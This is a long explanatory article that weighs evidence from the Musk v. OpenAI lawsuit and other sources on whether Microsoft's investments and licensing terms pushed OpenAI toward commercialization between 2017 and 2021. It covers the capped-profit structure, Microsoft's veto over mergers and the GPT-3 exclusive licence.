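# Did Microsoft's partnership push OpenAI toward faster commercialization?

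## What is the claim, and what evidence could settle it?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its research cost more than donors gave, so in 2019 it created a capped-profit company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. The nonprofit controlled this company. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors.

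Microsoft became the largest of those investors, committing about $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power through its cloud business, Azure. It licensed OpenAI's models and sold them in its own products, including the search engine Bing. The cloud business mattered more to Microsoft than the capped return. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told colleagues in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. Microsoft therefore stood to gain whenever people used OpenAI's models heavily, whichever company sold them. It had no vote on the nonprofit board, but the 2019 agreement let it block certain major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure.

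Critics say Microsoft's partnership pushed OpenAI toward faster commercialization, which means turning research into products and licences that customers pay for. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, made the claim bluntly to a jury in May 2026, arguing that after the $10 billion deal of 2023 OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety and enriched investors and insiders instead (Michigan Public, 2026). His argument combines several accusations, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

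### The money and the launches

GeekWire's reconstruction from the court documents supplies the dates of the investments and of ChatGPT's two launches, free and paid.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, with an option on a second billion |
| September 2020 | News breaks that Microsoft has an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more |
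| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free of charge |
| Late January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion |
| 1 February 2023 | OpenAI starts selling ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

The $10 billion investment cannot have paid for ChatGPT's launch or hurried it, because ChatGPT came out about eight weeks earlier. The prospect of the investment might have hurried the launch, since the two companies had been negotiating since the previous summer, while OpenAI was still building the product. The 2021 deal also complicates the question, because neither company disclosed it until January 2023. For almost two years, outsiders who argued about Microsoft's influence knew of a $1 billion commitment when the total was as much as $3 billion.

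### What Microsoft might have changed, and how

The claim covers three different effects. One is faster launches: a shorter wait between having a working model and putting it in front of the public. Another is more commercial aims, which show up in revenue targets, sales staff, paid tiers and exclusive licences. The last is weaker safety checks, meaning that OpenAI skipped or hurried reviews it had promised, or that the people who could stop a release lost the power to do so. (One such check was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel that Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release.)

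Commercializing a product is different from releasing it hastily. A company may test a product for a year and then charge a great deal for it, or give away something it has barely tested. ChatGPT started as a free release, which Altman described as a "research preview" of existing technology, and the subscription followed two months later. Someone who thinks the launch was hasty still has to show separately that it was commercial and that the haste reduced safety.

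Haste could also have arisen in three ways. The first is funding dependence, in which a company's need for an investor's money and computing power can shape its choices even if the investor gives no instructions. OpenAI was heavily dependent. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has written that it relied on a single supplier of computing power as late as about 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Musk–OpenAI Fight Signals AI Antitrust Battle* (2026) summarizes an argument by Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, that the larger issue in the OpenAI dispute is whether leading AI firms stay independent or come to depend on technology giants for capital, cloud infrastructure and operational support.

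Direct pressure means a specific request, target or deadline that Microsoft gave OpenAI. If there was one, somebody probably wrote it down.

Race pressure is the fear that a rival, above all Google, will get there first. OpenAI could feel it without Microsoft. Musk testified that he and the other founders meant OpenAI as a counterpoint to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the rivalry is as old as the organization. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). But Microsoft had its own reasons to fear Google and could have passed that fear on to OpenAI. Where race pressure influenced OpenAI's decisions, it therefore matters whether the fear came from OpenAI or Microsoft.

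### Enabling a choice and pushing for it

A bank that lends a restaurant owner money for a second branch enables the expansion. It also pushes the owner if the loan requires the branch to open by June. Microsoft plainly enabled OpenAI's commercialization. Large models need a lot of computing power, and Microsoft paid for most of OpenAI's. Without that money, OpenAI would presumably have released less, or later. But this does little to support the claim that Microsoft pushed OpenAI, since the same would be true of any funder.

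Microsoft's importance even as an enabler depends on whether OpenAI could have gone elsewhere. In its first years, it could. OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud before moving to Microsoft's in 2016. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for a very large amount of computing power to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's executives found the price too high and declined, so OpenAI took the project to Google. It is much harder to say whether anyone else would have offered $10 billion in January 2023.

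Microsoft pushed OpenAI only if OpenAI's leaders made different choices from the ones they would have made with the same money from a backer who cared less about products. Direct pressure counts as pushing if it changed those choices. Funding dependence is a borderline case, because a company that expects to need another investment next year may try to please its investor without being asked. The investor's wishes then affect the company's choices, though no one has pushed it in the ordinary sense.

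The rival view is that OpenAI's leaders, Altman most of all, set the pace themselves and used Microsoft to pay for it, so a different investor would have financed much the same launches. An email from February 2021 seems to fit this view. Altman, then negotiating the second investment, told Microsoft's team that he would happily move a long way from the draft terms and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we ...". He may have been in a hurry to commercialize, but he could equally have been telling Microsoft's team what they wanted to hear because he needed the investment. Much of the other evidence can also be read either way.

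### Five tests

The simplest check is whether the behaviour began before Microsoft's deal with OpenAI in July 2019. If OpenAI was already planning to sell its work or withholding it from the public, then Microsoft did not start that behaviour, though it may have strengthened it. Microsoft may have had some influence before then, since it had been supplying cheap computing power since 2016, but its approval rights and its licence date from the 2019 deal.

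The best possible evidence of direct pressure would be a message in which a Microsoft executive asks OpenAI for a release date, a price or a revenue figure. Finding no such message would not entirely clear Microsoft, because OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's funding could have sped up commercialization without anyone making a request.

If Microsoft asked for something and Altman's team argued, stalled or bargained, then the two companies wanted different things and Microsoft was applying pressure. If OpenAI agreed at once, or had proposed the idea itself, that supports the rival view. But a dependent company may give in without arguing, so OpenAI's agreement is stronger evidence when it volunteered before anyone asked.

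If Microsoft was the main source of OpenAI's haste, OpenAI should have become more patient as it gained other suppliers, its own revenue and more freedom from Microsoft. That freedom grew in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a more conventional one. Microsoft kept about 27 percent of the new company but lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work, and within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Comparing OpenAI's behavior before and after this change is closer to an experiment than the other checks are, but still not very close, because by then OpenAI had picked up commercial habits and new investors, and its competitors had changed too.

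Another test is to compare OpenAI with laboratories that Microsoft did not back. Google faced the same market in 2022 and 2023, as did Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. If they released models just as hastily, competition explains more of OpenAI's speed than the partnership does. But they were partly reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so their conduct before then is a better comparison.

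### The lawsuit and what it decided

Most of what outsiders know about the partnership's inner workings comes from the lawsuit Musk v. OpenAI (docketed as Musk v. Altman). Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in February 2018 and sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had funded. According to *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026), he wanted OpenAI to revert to a nonprofit, both men to lose their posts, and OpenAI and Microsoft to pay about $150 billion to an OpenAI nonprofit.

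Musk's case narrowed before it reached a jury. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial, which left only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case against OpenAI without a trial but granted part of Microsoft's motion, in an order that FindLaw reproduces. By April, Microsoft faced only a claim of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026).

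The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the jurors never needed to reach the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach, while the Daily Journal reports that they also found in Microsoft's favour because the claim was late. Either way, The Decoder, which published part of the verdict form, found that the jurors had answered only questions about time limits, so nobody has ruled on whether Microsoft helped OpenAI break a promise.

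Even a verdict on the merits would have left much of this question open. The dispute was about a charity's assets and who profited from them, which bears on how commercial OpenAI became but hardly on how fast it launched products. The trial also barely covered safety. Each side accused the other of neglecting it, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject, Law360 reported, and she would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. The thin trial evidence on safety checks is therefore partly a result of her rulings, and is not a sign that the checks were sound.

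Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). His lawyers were preparing the appeal on 26 May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*), but it is unclear whether they filed it. Attention moved to his antitrust claims, which the trial had left aside. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge to mediate those and every other claim without a final judgment (MLex, 2026, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*). Nine days later Swift and Wilts (2026,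 *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*) described an order that could bring the antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft before the court, but doubted that the claims would get far.

### How far to trust the evidence

The documents are real, and many were written as decisions were being made, which makes them better evidence than anyone's memory. But Musk's lawyers chose them. GeekWire warns that the exhibits it read are a partial record, picked to support his case, and the public versions have names and figures blacked out. An email in which an executive asks for a launch date would still be good evidence that he asked. The absence of an email is much weaker evidence, because Musk's side had no reason to file emails in which Microsoft counselled patience or OpenAI refused a request, if there were any.

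The time limit also gave each side a legal motive to shape its account of when OpenAI turned commercial, which the timing test depends on. Musk had to date the betrayal late to keep his case alive, and he said he recognized it only in late 2022, over the $10 billion deal. OpenAI and Microsoft gained by arguing that earlier events should have alerted him. The dates of the documents are therefore more reliable evidence than either side's account.

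The people involved also had motives. Musk runs a competitor, xAI, and the defendants said he sued to help it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Altman and Brockman were defending their jobs. Several witnesses called Altman dishonest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of those who gave depositions (sworn testimony recorded before a trial) had quarrelled with him, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board that dismissed him in November 2023. Their grievance was with Altman, not particularly with Microsoft, and it may colour what they say when they blame him for OpenAI's haste. Where they trace pressure to Microsoft, their accounts deserve somewhat more weight because they had less reason to blame it.

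## Did OpenAI turn commercial before Microsoft invested?

OpenAI's founders agreed in the summer of 2017, two years before Microsoft invested, that they wanted a for-profit company, and they announced one in March 2019. OpenAI launched its first commercial product in June 2020, almost a year after the investment. OpenAI therefore turned commercial before Microsoft invested if "commercial" means taking investors' money, but afterward if it means selling products to customers.

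### The founders plan a company

In November 2015, weeks before OpenAI launched, Musk wrote to Altman that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better than a pure nonprofit, according to emails OpenAI (2024) published. Altman kept to the nonprofit plan, but the question of structure came up again in 2017 because of the cost of computing.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's research chief, explained the problem to Musk in two emails that summer. Until then, Google's extra hardware had let it run more experiments but not bigger ones, so small laboratories could keep up. But engineers had learned to link hundreds of processors, and a laboratory with a large cluster could now run one big experiment about a hundred times faster. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI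 had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

He also wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year. This ambition made OpenAI expensive to run before any investor could influence it. A laboratory willing to study safety while staying slightly behind Google could have operated with far less money.

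The day after Sutskever's second email, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right choice early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed nonprofit research until the end of 2017, followed by a for-profit company for AI research and hardware. In August OpenAI's system beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk called this the "triggering event", and the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating terms.

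Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk told the others his control would be temporary but would not sign a contract saying so. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with absolute control of AGI, and he broke off the talks.

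OpenAI published these emails to use against Musk, so it had reason to pick the ones in which he sounds most eager. But Musk himself testified that he had supported a for-profit entity, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and said that he objected to how Altman and Brockman later used it.

The founders' finances also played some part. In their September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of a "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. In November, Brockman wrote in his journal that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces more of that entry, in which Brockman ranked such a company first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do something on their own third.

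Nothing in the published emails suggests that Microsoft prompted any of this. At the time, its executives were trying to limit what they spent on OpenAI.

### Microsoft hesitates

Microsoft was first interested in OpenAI for marketing. Its draft terms of September 2016, included in the LessWrong collection *OpenAI email archives*, offered $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would also try out Microsoft's software and help "evangelize" it. Microsoft did not ask for products or a share of any revenue in the draft. Musk replied that the offer made him feel nauseous, and that OpenAI should accept spare computing time but no duty to advertise.

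The cost of supporting OpenAI soon exceeded what the publicity was worth to Microsoft. The Dota 2 project that Microsoft turned down would have taken 10,000 servers with the latest processors. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told chief executive Satya Nadella in August 2017 that he would not "take a complete bath" for the sake of the attention, GeekWire reports. By January 2018, another executive had found nobody at Microsoft willing to sponsor a bigger deal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Scott mainly worried that if Microsoft said no, OpenAI might go to Amazon and disparage Azure as it left.

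Brockman proposed the for-profit company in July 2017, and Microsoft's Zander refused OpenAI cheap computing in August, so the refusal could not have been the origin of the plan. It may still have made the plan harder to drop, because a nonprofit that cannot get cheap computing has to find money somewhere, such as from investors.

On 7 March 2018, Scott learned that OpenAI planned to set up a commercial arm. He emailed Nadella and others, wondering whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission and invested anyway.

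Scott gave a narrower explanation when he testified in May 2026, according to GeekWire. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching to Microsoft. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, not Musk. OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he feared that more talks would be a distraction.

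His explanation is plausible but doesn't fully account for the email, because "ideologically" is an odd word for a question about legal standing. Scott also testified that he had not known whether OpenAI released its work openly, and Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Microsoft's chief scientist had told him that it did. The dispute matters little to the question of who started OpenAI's commercial turn, because on either reading OpenAI brought the plan to Microsoft 16 months before the investment, and Microsoft's technology chief had misgivings about it.

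### A company with nothing to sell

After Musk left the board, Altman kept looking for money. In January 2018, he and the others had considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency to the public, but the idea failed after some of the safety staff worried about unintended effects and Musk withdrew his support.

By late March Altman's idea was closer to the eventual design. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told him that Altman was thinking of letting four or five large corporations invest, with their returns capped at 50 times their investment. She added that the corporations seemed willing to invest just for access. A month later she wrote that most of the money in the first round would probably come from Hoffman, and that some corporations might join.

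At a dinner with Altman later in 2018, Scott learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new capped-profit structure and that Hoffman was investing and joining the nonprofit's board. Scott testified that he found the structure "surprising and interesting" and had never seen one like it. Since it surprised Microsoft's own technology chief, Microsoft probably did not design it, although the company did have a personal link to the new venture through Hoffman before it had a contract.

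OpenAI announced the company on 11 March 2019. The first investors were Hoffman's charitable organization and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and OpenAI capped their returns at 100 times their investment, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was twice the figure Altman had floated a year before. OpenAI's term sheet urged investors to think of their money as if it were a donation, which Musk's lawyers raised repeatedly at trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). In July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly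 constraining nor terribly altruistic".

At least one director, Holden Karnofsky, opposed the change. He argued that the new structure seriously undervalued the nonprofit's share, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (2026). Notes from the time show that he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees also remember him abstaining.

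OpenAI was probably less independent of Microsoft than the four months between the new company's announcement and Microsoft's investment suggest. When Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March, he said OpenAI was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. He did not name the investor, but Microsoft is the obvious candidate, since he had told Musk in December that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI may well have finished the structure with Microsoft's investment in mind, but it had been working on the idea for much longer and with several possible investors in mind.

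When OpenAI announced the new company, it wrote that it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. The draft that Altman sent to Musk did allow for revenue from sources that would not distract from research, such as licensing. So OpenAI had considered licensing before it signed with Microsoft, but only as a sideline.

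### What the 2019 deal gave each side

The deal of July 2019 had four main parts: cash, an exclusive cloud contract, a commercial licence and approval rights. Fortune (2019) reported that some of the $1 billion would return to Microsoft as payment for Azure. The cloud contract made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider, so OpenAI could no longer bargain by turning to a competitor, as it had in early 2018 when Microsoft was slow to act and OpenAI went to see Amazon. The licence let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology in its own business, and Microsoft became the "preferred partner" for commercializing anything short of AGI. Fortune also reported that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

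Brockman explained OpenAI's reasons in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI* (OpenAI, 22 July 2019). He wrote that increasingly powerful AI needed a great deal of capital for computing. Building a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost, but it "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its technologies and have Microsoft commercialize them.

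Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, had raised this worry about focus when he wrote to Musk in January 2018. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but warned that building a product from scratch would take attention away from research and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions".

By Brockman's account, OpenAI made the deal partly to avoid becoming a product company. Microsoft would deal with customers while OpenAI did research. His announcement contains no release date or revenue target, which is some evidence against direct pressure from Microsoft at this stage, though companies seldom publish such things. In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) promised research progress, saying the two companies would "accelerate breakthroughs in AI".

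But once OpenAI planned to pay for its research by licensing technology, a new model was worth more if Microsoft could put it into a product. Brockman saw no conflict, telling Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. The decision formally remained OpenAI's, but in practice its freedom to refuse would depend on how soon it needed more of Microsoft's money.

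The approval rights came from the voting rules of the new company, a limited partnership. The nonprofit managed it, while the investors, as limited partners, supplied capital and had no part in running it. For certain "Major Decisions", however, OpenAI needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution among these decisions.

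Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of the total, which left the other investors with 15 percent of the votes between them, far short of a majority. Microsoft could therefore block a merger or any similar decision on its own. OpenAI also seems to have raised little elsewhere. If the 85 percent includes Microsoft's full $1 billion, the other investors together had put in less than $180 million.

Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's share had at one point reached 98 percent. He acknowledged that the share gave Microsoft effective approval rights over major transactions, but said the company had never rejected a request. Musk's lawyers argued that this amounted to control.

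Wetter's testimony is weaker evidence of a hands-off investor than it first appears. A company that knows its investor can veto a plan will usually ask informally first, and will drop plans it expects the investor to reject. A veto can therefore shape decisions for years without being used. But Microsoft could not use its veto to order a launch or set a price, and GeekWire's list includes no decisions about launches or prices. The approval rights explain a lot about who could merge with OpenAI or restructure it, but very little about why OpenAI released products when it did.

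The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also examined Microsoft's power over OpenAI in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy since 2019, according to Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI*. The regulator examined whether this influence had since grown into actual control, and concluded that the partnership was not a merger it could review. Microsoft's admission does not show what it used this ability for.

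### The merger veto

The approval rights conflicted with one of OpenAI's safety promises. OpenAI's 2018 charter included what insiders call the merge-and-assist clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. The clause was meant to prevent a final race in which each laboratory cut corners for fear of losing. In its draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values even if investors got nothing.

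According to Farrow and Marantz, Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations with Microsoft, with the merge-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it out to him and then made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

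Amodei now competes with OpenAI, and he disliked Altman by the time he left. But he took notes during his years at the company, more than 200 pages of them according to Tech Brew, and the June 2019 memo supports the most important part of his story. It lists mergers among the decisions that needed investors' approval, so the provision existed regardless of what Altman said about it.

It is harder to judge how much this weakened the clause. The "eighty per cent" estimate came from a man who was angry. OpenAI could have stopped competing and lent its researchers to a rival without a legal merger, and nothing on GeekWire's list would have let Microsoft forbid this. OpenAI had also said that every investor signed an agreement putting the charter ahead of profits. Still, OpenAI had given the decision on a merger to Microsoft, which had the most to lose from one. A laboratory that stopped competing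 would have had less to license to Microsoft and less need of Azure, so Microsoft would have had strong commercial reasons to refuse.

No published document shows that Microsoft had the charter in mind when it obtained a say over mergers, which investors often ask for. The evidence against Altman is stronger, because he had accepted Amodei's first demand before OpenAI signed terms that undercut it. This is the earliest clear case of the partnership weakening a safety commitment. It did not affect how fast OpenAI released anything, since the clause concerned a situation that had not yet arisen.

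### Why the Anthropic founders left

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. They could have left over the veto in 2019 but stayed for at least six months after Amodei found the provision, which suggests that the Microsoft deal was not their only reason for leaving.

In his notes, Dario Amodei describes a series of worsening quarrels in between. In one, Altman called in the Amodeis and said a senior executive had told him they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying anything like that. Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". Dario Amodei concluded in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

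In the chapter *Gods and Demons* of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao treats the Microsoft deal as one grievance within a larger disagreement. The people who left OpenAI took the risk of AI devastating civilization much more seriously than Altman and the other executives did. By her account, Amodei was angry that Altman had not been open about the deal. He saw this as part of Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, which he thought was dangerous in someone building AGI.

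Hao also describes Amodei as wanting to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. Someone with that view could accept a billion dollars of computing power and still object to selling the results. This fits the timing of his departure better than the veto does, because OpenAI started selling products in 2020. However, he does not say in any of the published extracts from his notes that the first product drove him out.

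The deal thus seems to have contributed to the departures mainly by destroying Amodei's trust in Altman. Its indirect effect may have been larger, because the people who left were among those at OpenAI most inclined to argue for caution, and they were gone by the time it negotiated the next investment.

### The first product

Microsoft's money produced results quickly. Scott testified that the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit were among the first users.

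In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) said that commercial products were one way to make sure it had enough funding to succeed. It also hoped to learn from real use how to deploy stronger systems safely. It gave three reasons for selling access to the models instead of publishing them for download. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that only big companies could have run them. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not take back a published model.

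The point about misuse was serious, and OpenAI had worried a year earlier that people would use GPT-2, the previous model, for disinformation. But the argument was also convenient, because OpenAI could charge for the arrangement it considered safer. Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep its models closed long before it had a paying customer or a deal with Microsoft.

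The API was a clear change of course. Eleven months before he co-wrote its announcement, Brockman had written that building a product would mean changing OpenAI's focus. The 2019 agreement, as far as anyone has described it, did not require OpenAI to release a product. OpenAI could have met its terms by licensing technology to Microsoft and leaving the products to Microsoft. It went further on its own initiative, and no published message shows Microsoft asking it to. Microsoft did benefit, because the API ran on Azure.

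OpenAI became more commercial in 2020 without being especially hasty or obviously more careless. It opened the API as a private test for approved customers, reviewed every application before it could go live, and said it would block uses such as harassment, spam and disinformation campaigns. These conditions were stricter than those for ChatGPT two years later, when anyone could sign up.

The GPT-3 licence followed on 22 September. OpenAI announced (2020) that Microsoft would use GPT-3 in its own products and services, and that API customers would notice no difference. OpenAI did not use the word "exclusive", but Microsoft was the exclusive licensee, as ETCentric's *Microsoft Inks Deal with OpenAI for Exclusive GPT-3 License* (2020) reported. Other companies could still pay for access to GPT-3 through the API but could not license the model itself.

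Musk tweeted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. According to notes from a Microsoft meeting that October, executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should give some thought to Musk's view.

The exclusive licence is the best evidence from these years that the partnership changed what OpenAI sold and to whom. An API open to all approved customers fits OpenAI's stated aim of spreading the benefits of AI widely, but the only apparent reason for exclusivity is that Microsoft valued it. OpenAI may have offered it willingly or felt unable to refuse its only large investor. Microsoft made its second investment six months later.

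### Was there another way to pay for it?

Altman testified at trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money needed to develop powerful AI safely, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. After the 2017 talks failed, Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and later billions, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. OpenAI had also wanted a for-profit arm to attract talent, according to Ruwitch's (2026) *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Brockman had told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people to rivals almost entirely over pay.

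Molo, Musk's lawyer, replied that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. That was three times Microsoft's first investment, but OpenAI was a laboratory less than three years old, without Stanford's generations of rich graduates to ask for money. Altman answered that he did not believe he could have got $200 billion, the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company, into a nonprofit through philanthropy. He is probably right, but this is somewhat beside the point, because nobody in 2018 was trying to raise $200 billion and the stake is worth that much only because the company later succeeded.

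The founders' estimates from the time are more useful. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations if they made a determined effort. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. He said Karnofsky, who ran a large charitable funder and disliked the for-profit plan, might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky had not committed to this. In November Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018 and added that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster" just then. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively.

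OpenAI was not about to run out of money when it signed with Microsoft. With some luck, it could have continued as a nonprofit for several more years on donations, at a scale well below Google's, but it could not have trained the largest models in the world. Altman's argument holds if OpenAI had to stay at the front of the field, which the founders had believed since 2017, before Microsoft invested. This belief about strategy was sincere and may have been right, since a laboratory that falls behind has less influence over how others build AGI.

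Even if OpenAI needed investors, that did not mean one of them had to supply 85 percent of the capital. In March 2018 Altman had been thinking of four or five large corporations. If five had invested equal amounts, each would have held 20 percent of the votes on major decisions, and no single company could have stopped a merger. They would also have had competing interests in where OpenAI bought its computing and who could license its models. Altman could reply that he tried something like this without success. He testified that the first sale of equity raised far less than OpenAI wanted, and the size of Microsoft's share supports his account. It is not on record whether the other corporations refused or offered terms that OpenAI disliked.

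When Sutskever and Brockman turned Musk down in September 2017, they also objected to making a major purchase through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns, which was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". Microsoft has the same duty. But it asked for less than Musk, who had wanted to run the company. Microsoft wanted a veto and a licence, which may be why OpenAI found its terms acceptable. Each concession to Microsoft made it harder for OpenAI to turn to anyone else. By early 2021, when OpenAI needed money again, it was committed to Azure, Microsoft held the only licence to GPT-3, and a merger with another backer would have needed Microsoft's consent.

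## Did Microsoft press OpenAI for revenue in 2022 and early 2023?

Altman was seeking more investment from Microsoft in February 2021 when he offered to make its team a lot of money "as quickly as we can". In the same email, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to do everything it could to make them commercially successful and that he hoped they would be "enthusiastic about making this additional investment soon", GeekWire reports. The companies signed the following month. No published message from those negotiations shows Microsoft asking for speed before Altman offered it.

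OpenAI made large concessions to get the money. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers described the terms. The 2019 agreement had given Microsoft a licence to a single model. The new one let Microsoft commercialize every model OpenAI developed during the agreement, short of AGI, and place up to ten employees at OpenAI, and it required the companies to share revenue. Three months later Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers and its first product built on OpenAI's technology.

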